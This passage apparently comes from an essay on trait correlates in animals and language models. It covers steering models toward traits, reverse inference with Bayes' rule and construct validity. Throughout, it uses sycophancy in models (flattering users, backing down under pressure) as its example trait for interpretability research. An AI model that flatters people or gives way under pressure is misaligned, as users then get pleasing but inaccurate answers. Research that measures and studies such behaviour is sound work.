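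Steering has side effects on other traits too. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward two general traits at once, for all 171 possible pairs. Both traits appeared clearly in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and in the other 40 both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering toward each trait alone. Some combinations, such as humorous and somber, would be difficult for any writer. Adding two directions at full strength also pushes the activations further than adding one, which may have damaged the responses regardless of the traits.

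### Prediction and replication

Trait directions pass the test of prediction more easily than most animal correlates because researchers name the trait first, build the direction and then check whether it has the expected effect. Chen and colleagues' forecasts of how training data would change a model are an even better example of prediction.

Researchers have some freedom in choosing the layer and the steering strength. When Hsu and colleagues used a fixed rule for the layer instead of selecting one for each model, the match in the largest instruction-trained Qwen model fell from .66 to .51. The average change across all 14 models was .035, so the choice usually matters little. But a study that reports only its most successful model may overstate the match.

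Steering results have also replicated far better than findings on the vasopressin gene. Different teams have steered Qwen, Llama and OLMo models toward sycophancy, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained broadly similar results with Apertus-8B, which has different training data. These replications are not fully independent, because Chen, Feng, Ma, Moskvoretskii and their colleagues all used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, much as several chimpanzee studies used the same colony.

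### What steering proves

Steering a language model gives researchers more control than they have in animal experiments. Kohn needed about a year to change the ranks of 45 macaques once each. A vasopressin injection spreads through tissue and takes time to wear off. With steering, a researcher can add an exact amount of a trait direction, compare the model with itself on the same prompt, repeat the test a thousand times and then remove the change completely. Adding a random direction of the same length serves as a control.

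If steering a model toward sycophancy increases flattery and steering it in random directions does not, the sycophancy direction can affect behavior. We have no comparable evidence for most of the animal correlates.

But as with the hamsters' vasopressin injections, the experiment shows only that the direction can affect flattery. It doesn't show what makes the model flatter people when nobody is steering it, and the steering may be unnaturally strong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues expressed steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations, which allows comparisons between versions of a model. A multiple of the ordinary variation in the projection would be more informative. If steering worked only at ten times that variation, the direction could hardly explain why some ordinary responses are more sycophantic than others.

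Different directions can also steer equally well. Suppose that the later layers in the two-number example use only the first number. Steering with (2, 0) and steering with (2, 5) would then change the text in exactly the same way, but the two directions would score responses very differently. On the second direction, a frank response at (1, 4) has a projection of 4.09, while the average sycophantic response at (3, 1) has a projection of only 2.04. A researcher who chose the second direction because it steered well would therefore rate the frank response as more sycophantic than the average sycophantic one.

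Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a general version of this for small amounts of steering. If moving along even one direction doesn't change the later layers' output, infinitely many steering directions will have the same effect. They also tried to show this in practice with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They built two directions for each of five traits, one from the difference between two groups of responses and one by principal component analysis. The pairs had cosine similarities between −.54 and .32, but steering with either direction in a pair gave similar trait scores, at most .27 standard deviations apart.

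These experiments are less convincing than the proof, because two directions that both had little effect would also give similar scores. In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction at right angles to the steering direction and of the same length. This changed Qwen's raw outputs by 85 to 105 percent as much as steering did. The extra direction clearly affected the model, even if the trait scores for its text hardly changed.

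OLMo provides separate evidence that quite different directions can steer the same trait. The early directions worked in the finished model, although their similarity to the later ones was about .3. They may have worked only through the part they shared with the later ones. A researcher who tested only the early direction would still have seen it work, and might have concluded that the finished model uses it.

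A direction can also correlate with what a situation calls for without controlling how the model responds. Kumar and colleagues predicted from a model's activations whether a request for advice called for comfort, a challenge or practical help, using human replies as the standard. The predictions were more accurate than the model's own replies, which did not reliably take the approach that the request called for. Steering changed how often the model used each approach but did not reliably improve the advice.

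To find out what normally produces a trait, researchers can hold the projection at its average while the model answers ordinary questions:

adjusted activation = activation − (projection − average projection) × direction scaled to a length of 1

If removing the sycophancy direction makes sycophantic responses frank and leaves the others unchanged, the model's ordinary sycophancy depends on that direction. If nothing changes, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may have a second way of producing the trait. Subtracting a fixed amount along the direction, as Chen and colleagues did after fine-tuning, is a different test because it may offset the trait whatever its cause, just as a sedative can calm an aggressive monkey without showing what made it aggressive.

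The same adjustment could test whether a direction explains differences between models. Researchers could have people rate 30 versions of one model for sycophancy, without knowing which version they were using, and then set the projection to the same value in every version. If a new group of raters gave the adjusted versions much more similar scores, the direction would account for a good part of the difference the first group found.

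## What an internal correlate cannot establish

Suppose the test with 30 versions of a model succeeded, and a sycophancy direction accounted for most of the differences between people's ratings. This wouldn't establish that "sycophancy" is the right name for the direction, that every response with a high projection is sycophantic, that sycophancy has a single cause inside the model, or that the model feels any wish to please. People draw similar conclusions from correlates in animals, and each needs a premise that the correlate doesn't supply.

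### From a correlate to the trait's name

The argument for a trait's name usually runs like this:

1. Subjects rated higher on "fearful" have more of some correlate.
2. If the ratings measured fearfulness, we would expect them to.
3. Therefore, the ratings measure fearfulness.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because we might expect the same correlation if the ratings measured arousal, low rank or poor health.

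Brazilian researchers have bred two lines of rats, one that freezes a lot in a place it has learned to fear and one that freezes very little. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience* (McNaughton and Lages, 2024) reviews their other differences. The high-freezing rats fit the label "anxious" well. They have more corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, they behave anxiously in mazes, and anti-anxiety drugs reduce their freezing. But the low-freezing rats don't seem to be less anxious than ordinary rats. They respond unusually to two drugs that act on the dopamine system, and researchers are investigating whether they resemble people with attention disorders.

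A rater who scored both lines of rats from "calm" to "fearful" would probably call the low-freezing line calm, and the scores would probably correlate with corticosterone. The name would then be accurate at only one end of the scale.

*A balloon effect* (2026) found that 77 to 95 percent of the reproducible change that a trait produced in a language model's activations was common to all traits. It also found that loving, hating or just thinking about something had similar effects, so a direction that researchers called "love" might mostly represent attention to something.

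Defenders of personality scales can reply that a trait name is only meant to describe behavior. McNaughton and Lages quote the psychologist Colin DeYoung, who rejects the idea that trait measures capture only how people talk. He points to good evidence that people who score high on extraversion are more gregarious, assertive and talkative in their lives. If the name means only this, observing behavior tests a trait rating more directly than measuring any hormone does.

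To choose between two names for a correlate, researchers need situations in which the names lead to different predictions. For example, a playful chase excites a monkey without frightening it, so a correlate of arousal should rise during the chase and a correlate of fear should not.

Showing that a correlate is more closely linked to one trait than to another takes more animals than showing that it is linked to the first trait at all. Suppose a correlate has a true correlation of .4 with ratings of "fearful" and .2 with ratings of "excitable", and the two ratings correlate .5 with each other. A study of about 47 animals has an 80 percent chance of detecting the link with "fearful", but it would need about 175 to have the same chance of showing that this link is stronger than the one with "excitable". Most of the animal studies are too small to show such a difference reliably.

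### From a marker to the trait

Once researchers have found a correlate, they may use it as a marker, meaning a sign of the trait in a new case:

1. Subjects with the trait usually show the marker.
2. This subject shows the marker.
3. Therefore, this subject has the trait.

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) examines this kind of argument in brain research, where it is called reverse inference. Researchers usually establish that a mental process activates a brain region, then infer the process from activity in that region. Logically, this is a fallacy, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained. The inference would be valid only if nothing else activated the region.

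The marker can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(trait | marker) = P(marker | trait) × P(trait) / [P(marker | trait) × P(trait) + P(marker | no trait) × P(no trait)]

P(trait) is the prior, the probability of the trait before we know about the marker. Suppose that 30 percent of monkeys are nervous, and that high amygdala metabolism appears in 80 percent of nervous monkeys and 40 percent of the others. Then:

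P(nervous | high metabolism) = (.8 × .3) / (.8 × .3 + .4 × .7) = .24 / .52 = .46

In a colony of 100 monkeys, the marker appears in 24 of the 30 that are nervous and 28 of the 70 that are not. Finding the marker in a monkey raises the probability that it is nervous from 30 to 46 percent, so the monkey is still more likely not to be nervous.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two rates, which here is 80 to 40, or 2. Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language, using a database of published brain-imaging results. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8 percent). This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, so activity there raises the probability that a task involves language from 50 percent to only 69 percent. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence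 and one above 10 is strong.

Smaller areas were more selective, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. Hopkins and colleagues noted that their five areas in chimpanzees belong to a network involved in social behavior. The value of that observation as evidence depends on how often the same areas are active or enlarged for other reasons.

News reports often leave out this step. In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the New York Times about an article that cited activity in the insula, a brain region, as evidence that people love their iPhones. They pointed out that studies of decision making more often link the insula to negative emotions than to positive ones.

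A trait direction can mislead even when it is a much more selective marker, because the prior varies between settings. Suppose a high projection for sycophancy occurs in 90 percent of sycophantic responses and 5 percent of others, which gives a Bayes factor of 18. The table shows how likely a response with a high projection would be to be sycophantic in three settings.

| Setting | Share of responses that are sycophantic | Probability that a response with a high projection is sycophantic |
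|---|---|---|
| Test set with equal numbers of each kind | 50% | 95% |
| Emotional conversations | 30% | 89% |
| Coding questions | 1% | 15% |

Researchers often test directions on contrasting prompts, which make the trait about as common as its absence. If the trait is rare in coding answers, most of the answers flagged by a direction that looks almost perfect in such a test could still lack the trait. To interpret a high projection in ordinary use, we need to know how often responses without the trait also have one.

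Poldrack recommends combining brain activity with behavioral evidence that points to the same process. If a monkey with the first marker also had a second marker with the same rates, and the two were related only through nervousness, the probability that the monkey was nervous would rise to 63 percent. In practice, a bad day can affect both stress measures taken that day, so the second adds less than this.

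Poldrack also notes that behavior has the same weakness as brain activity. A monkey may freeze because it is afraid or for some other reason. Critics who reject brain markers as unselective therefore have to ask how selective the behavior is too.

### From a correlate to a single cause

A correlate can make a trait look like one thing inside the subject:

1. Fleeing, hiding and grimacing tend to go together, and raters call the pattern fearfulness.
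2. Some internal measurement goes with the fearfulness rating.
3. Therefore, the measurement has found the one thing that causes all three behaviors.

Researchers disagree about whether a test is valid only if the attribute it measures causes its scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Cronbach and Meehl had instead judged validity by the whole pattern of correlations. On the causal account, no correlation is enough to make a test valid, because two measurements can correlate without either measuring the other. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validity research should study how the attribute affects the scores.

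For a keeper's rating, the causal account would require finding out how a monkey's fearfulness affects what it does and what the keeper notices and remembers. Researchers could test part of this by showing raters two edited videos of the same monkey, one with the moments of fleeing removed. A hormone assay doesn't measure any of these steps, but the hormone is a candidate for the attribute itself, and it certainly exists and can be a target for experiments. Steering a language model fits the causal account better than most animal evidence does, because researchers change the candidate and see the ratings change, although an error shared with the judge model could produce the same result.

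In *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?*, Cramer, Van der Sluis and colleagues argue instead that traits result from thoughts, feelings and behaviors that affect one another. Thermometers give different readings because temperatures differ, but a flock is not a separate thing that makes birds fly together. Similarly, a monkey that avoids others might have few allies, lose more fights and therefore flee more often. Raters could accurately call it fearful even if no single quantity inside it produced the whole pattern. Borsboom also coauthored this paper, and the two positions are compatible. If fearfulness is like a flock, a fearfulness rating can summarize behavior well without measuring an attribute in the causal sense.

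The correlations between behaviors can't always decide between these views. Suppose A, B and C are three unrelated causes with equal variance, and each behavior depends on two of them:

fleeing = A + B

hiding = B + C

grimacing = C + A

Every pair of behaviors then correlates at .5, although no cause affects all three. The correlations would also all be .5 if one cause, F, affected every behavior and each behavior also had its own separate cause as large as F.

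An internal correlate can help here. A hormone that tracked F perfectly would correlate .71 with each behavior. A hormone that tracked A perfectly would correlate .71 with fleeing and with grimacing but 0 with hiding. It would still correlate .58 with the total score, which would be impressive in this field. Researchers can't tell from the correlation with the total alone which kind of hormone they have found, so they should also report the correlation with each behavior.

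An uneven pattern of correlations is better evidence than an even one. If a hormone responded equally to A, B and C, it would correlate .82 with each behavior, and researchers could easily mistake it for a single cause. The Wisconsin score for anxious temperament may also combine several causes, because the freezing, calling and cortisol measures that go into it are only weakly related. The score may be more like an index such as socioeconomic status, which combines income and education, than a thermometer reading.

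Defenders of biological traits accept part of this criticism. Wilt et al. (2012), in *Fundamental questions*, agree that we shouldn't treat a factor as real just because a statistical analysis produces it. But they argue that Cramer and colleagues overlook theories that propose specific causes in the nervous system linking genes to behavior. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* proposes replacing descriptive trait words, which may only group synonyms together, with the sensitivity of particular brain systems, such as the one that anti-anxiety drugs act on.

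Some critics of traits have also claimed too much. Replication Index's *the misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019) criticizes Cramer and colleagues for treating one statistical model's poor fit as evidence against the Big Five. A model with one cause per trait can fit badly simply because two items, such as "nervous" and "timid", have similar wording.

The older idea of a trait as a brain system leads to a clearer test. *Network Neuroscience and Personality* describes the psychologist Gordon Allport's definition of a trait as a system that makes different situations equivalent. An anxious person, for example, may respond in much the same way to a speech, an exam and a dark alley, though these have little in common physically. If fearfulness in monkeys is such a system, its correlate should respond to a stranger, a model snake and separation from the group, and the same monkeys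 should show the strongest response each time. A correlate that responded only to strangers would suggest a narrower trait.

*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues that psychologists should give up networks of expected correlations and judge a theory by how well it explains. On this view, a correlate is valuable if it helps explain behavior better than the trait word alone, whether it is the only cause or one of many.

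Sycophancy in language models raises the same question. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) treats it as a mixture of the six traits in HEXACO, an alternative to the Big Five. To find directions for sycophancy and the six traits in Llama and Qwen models, the researchers prepared 200 contrasting pairs for each.

Splitting a direction into parts doesn't show that the parts are separate causes, because the same direction can be split in many ways:

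(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + .5 × (1, −1)

Both sums are correct, and we can't call either more natural until we know how the model uses its activations. Researchers could find out by steering with each part separately and measuring flattery, agreement with false statements and backing down under pressure. If one part increased only flattery and another only backing down, "sycophancy" would be a name for several things that often occur together.

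### From fearful behavior to felt fear

Trait words such as "fearful" also suggest that the subject feels something. The argument from a correlate is an analogy with people:

1. This subject tends to act fearfully and has a correlate that frightened people also have.
2. Frightened people feel afraid.
3. Therefore, this subject feels afraid.

A disposition to act fearfully is a tendency to freeze, flee or scream when there is a threat, whereas felt fear is an experience. The questionnaire entry for "fearful" describes reactions to threats, so a keeper can apply it correctly without knowing what the animal feels. Even in people, the disposition can be present without the feeling, as when an anxious person is asleep. McNaughton and Lages distinguish trait anxiety, a lasting vulnerability, from state anxiety, which ends when the threat does.

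Some correlates make felt fear in animals more likely. Benzodiazepines are among the anti-anxiety drugs that reduce freezing in the high-freezing rats but not in the low-freezing ones. Doctors also prescribe them to anxious people, who often report feeling less anxious after taking them. McNaughton and Lages stress that evolution has preserved the basic brain systems for responding to danger from fish to primates. Similar systems that respond to similar drugs are a reason to suspect similar feelings, but they are not proof, because a drug could reduce freezing in a rat without changing any experience.

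The analogy is much weaker for language models. A model that has learned from human stories has to represent fear to write convincingly about a frightened character, whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic built its emotion directions from such stories. If we would expect to find a "fear" direction with the same high probability in a model that feels and in one that doesn't, the Bayes factor is 1, and finding the direction should make us neither more nor less confident that the model feels anything.

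Keepers' judgments of how happy their marmosets were correlated with hair cortisol. This correlation can't confirm that the marmosets were happy unless we have some other reason to think that happy marmosets have more cortisol. The problem matters more for ratings that refer directly to a feeling, as these do. It is no objection to ratings of how a model or a monkey behaves.

### Whether finding a correlate is trivial

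Critics can also object that a correlate was bound to exist. If two monkeys kept in the same conditions behave differently year after year, their bodies must differ in some way. In a language model, different responses always come with different activations. Finding a physical difference behind a difference in behavior would then be no more informative than finding that a trait is heritable, since Turkheimer's first law says that all human behavioral traits are.

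Researchers can find apparent correlates even where there is no trait. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The team had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with a version of BERT, an older language model, whose parameters had all been replaced with random numbers. A simple classifier could still use its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. The untrained network couldn't have understood the reviews, but its activations depended on which words they contained.

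The objection is right that the mere existence of a correlate shows very little. But a strong and specific link between a rating and a particular measurement chosen in advance is more informative, because nothing guarantees that such a link will exist.

A correlation between an activation and a trait rating is much stronger evidence if the researcher chose the activation beforehand. Suppose a researcher compares the ratings of 100 responses with the 3,584 activations at one layer of Qwen 2.5-7B, and the activations are unrelated to the ratings and to each other. About 179 activations will still correlate significantly with the ratings at the 5 percent level, and the strongest correlation will typically be about .36. Finding a correlation of .36 by searching all the activations is therefore not evidence of a relationship. If the researcher had chosen one activation beforehand, a correlation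 that strong would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 attempts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random parameters and checking whether the trained network does better. For classifiers like the one in the BERT example, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers could test trait directions the same way by feeding a trained model's sycophantic and frank responses to a randomized copy of the model. If the copy's activations separated the two groups equally well, the direction might reflect little more than the words in the responses.

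An internal correlate also may not be specific to the trait being rated. *From Epiphenomenon to Biologically Important Phenomena*, a defense of personality neuroscience, describes an early study by Canli and colleagues in which extraverted people had a stronger amygdala response to happy faces but not to fearful ones. A general tendency toward strong brain responses would have affected both. The paper also acknowledges that critics found early studies of this kind too small and statistically unreliable, so the result illustrates what a specific correlate would look like but is not well established.

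Strong links between internal measures and traits are rare. *Structural equation modeling of the associations between amygdala activation, personality, and internalizing* found mostly small but fairly robust links between amygdala activity, personality and psychiatric symptoms in a large sample of people. A small link can be real and interest neuroscientists but still give little support to any one person's rating.

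A good internal account should also predict things the trait word doesn't, including exceptions. Someone who knew only that the low-freezing rats looked calm would have no reason to expect them to respond unusually to dopamine drugs. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* compares such exceptions to the blind spot in the human eye, which makes little sense in a description of good eyesight but follows from how the eye evolved.

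### What a missing correlate shows

Bayes' rule applies to missing markers too. Of the 48 monkeys without high amygdala metabolism in the earlier example, only six are nervous, so the probability of nervousness falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. In this case the marker's absence is stronger evidence than its presence. But this holds only if 80 percent of nervous monkeys have the marker and the scan detects it reliably. For most trait ratings, nobody knows the corresponding figures.

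Wu and Chang (2025), in *From big associations to big practices*, note that many reported links between human personality and the brain failed to replicate. A failed replication is a good reason to doubt the original link, but a small replication can't show that there is no link.

Researchers may also miss a correlate because they summarize the measurement in the wrong way. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the responses fall into four equally common groups:

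| Response | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 1 | 1 |
| Sycophantic | −1 | −1 |
| Frank | 1 | −1 |
| Frank | −1 | 1 |

The activations for sycophantic and frank responses both average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction. But the activations still separate the two kinds of response perfectly, because their two numbers have the same sign in sycophantic responses and opposite signs in frank ones. The trait has an internal correlate in this example, but it doesn't lie along a single direction.

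Removing a correlate can fail to show whether it normally contributes to the trait. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. To find out whether the disabled part contributes, they would also have to disable the suspected backup.

A missing correlate is most informative when a theory clearly requires it. According to *Personality network neuroscience*, trait theory assumes that different traits have separate bases in the brain, that these are stable across time and situations, and that part of each can be detected even when the person is not in a situation that brings out the trait. If large studies with reliable scans repeatedly failed to find such a basis for fearfulness, that would be real evidence against fearfulness as a distinct brain system.

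Failing to find an internal correlate would be much weaker evidence against trait ratings than finding that they don't predict behavior. A keeper might correctly predict which monkeys will flee from a stranger even if one flees because of a past injury, another because of low rank and a third because of an unusually reactive amygdala. The nervousness ratings of infant macaques would therefore lose more support if larger studies found no link between the ratings and later freezing than if they found no link between the ratings and the amygdala.
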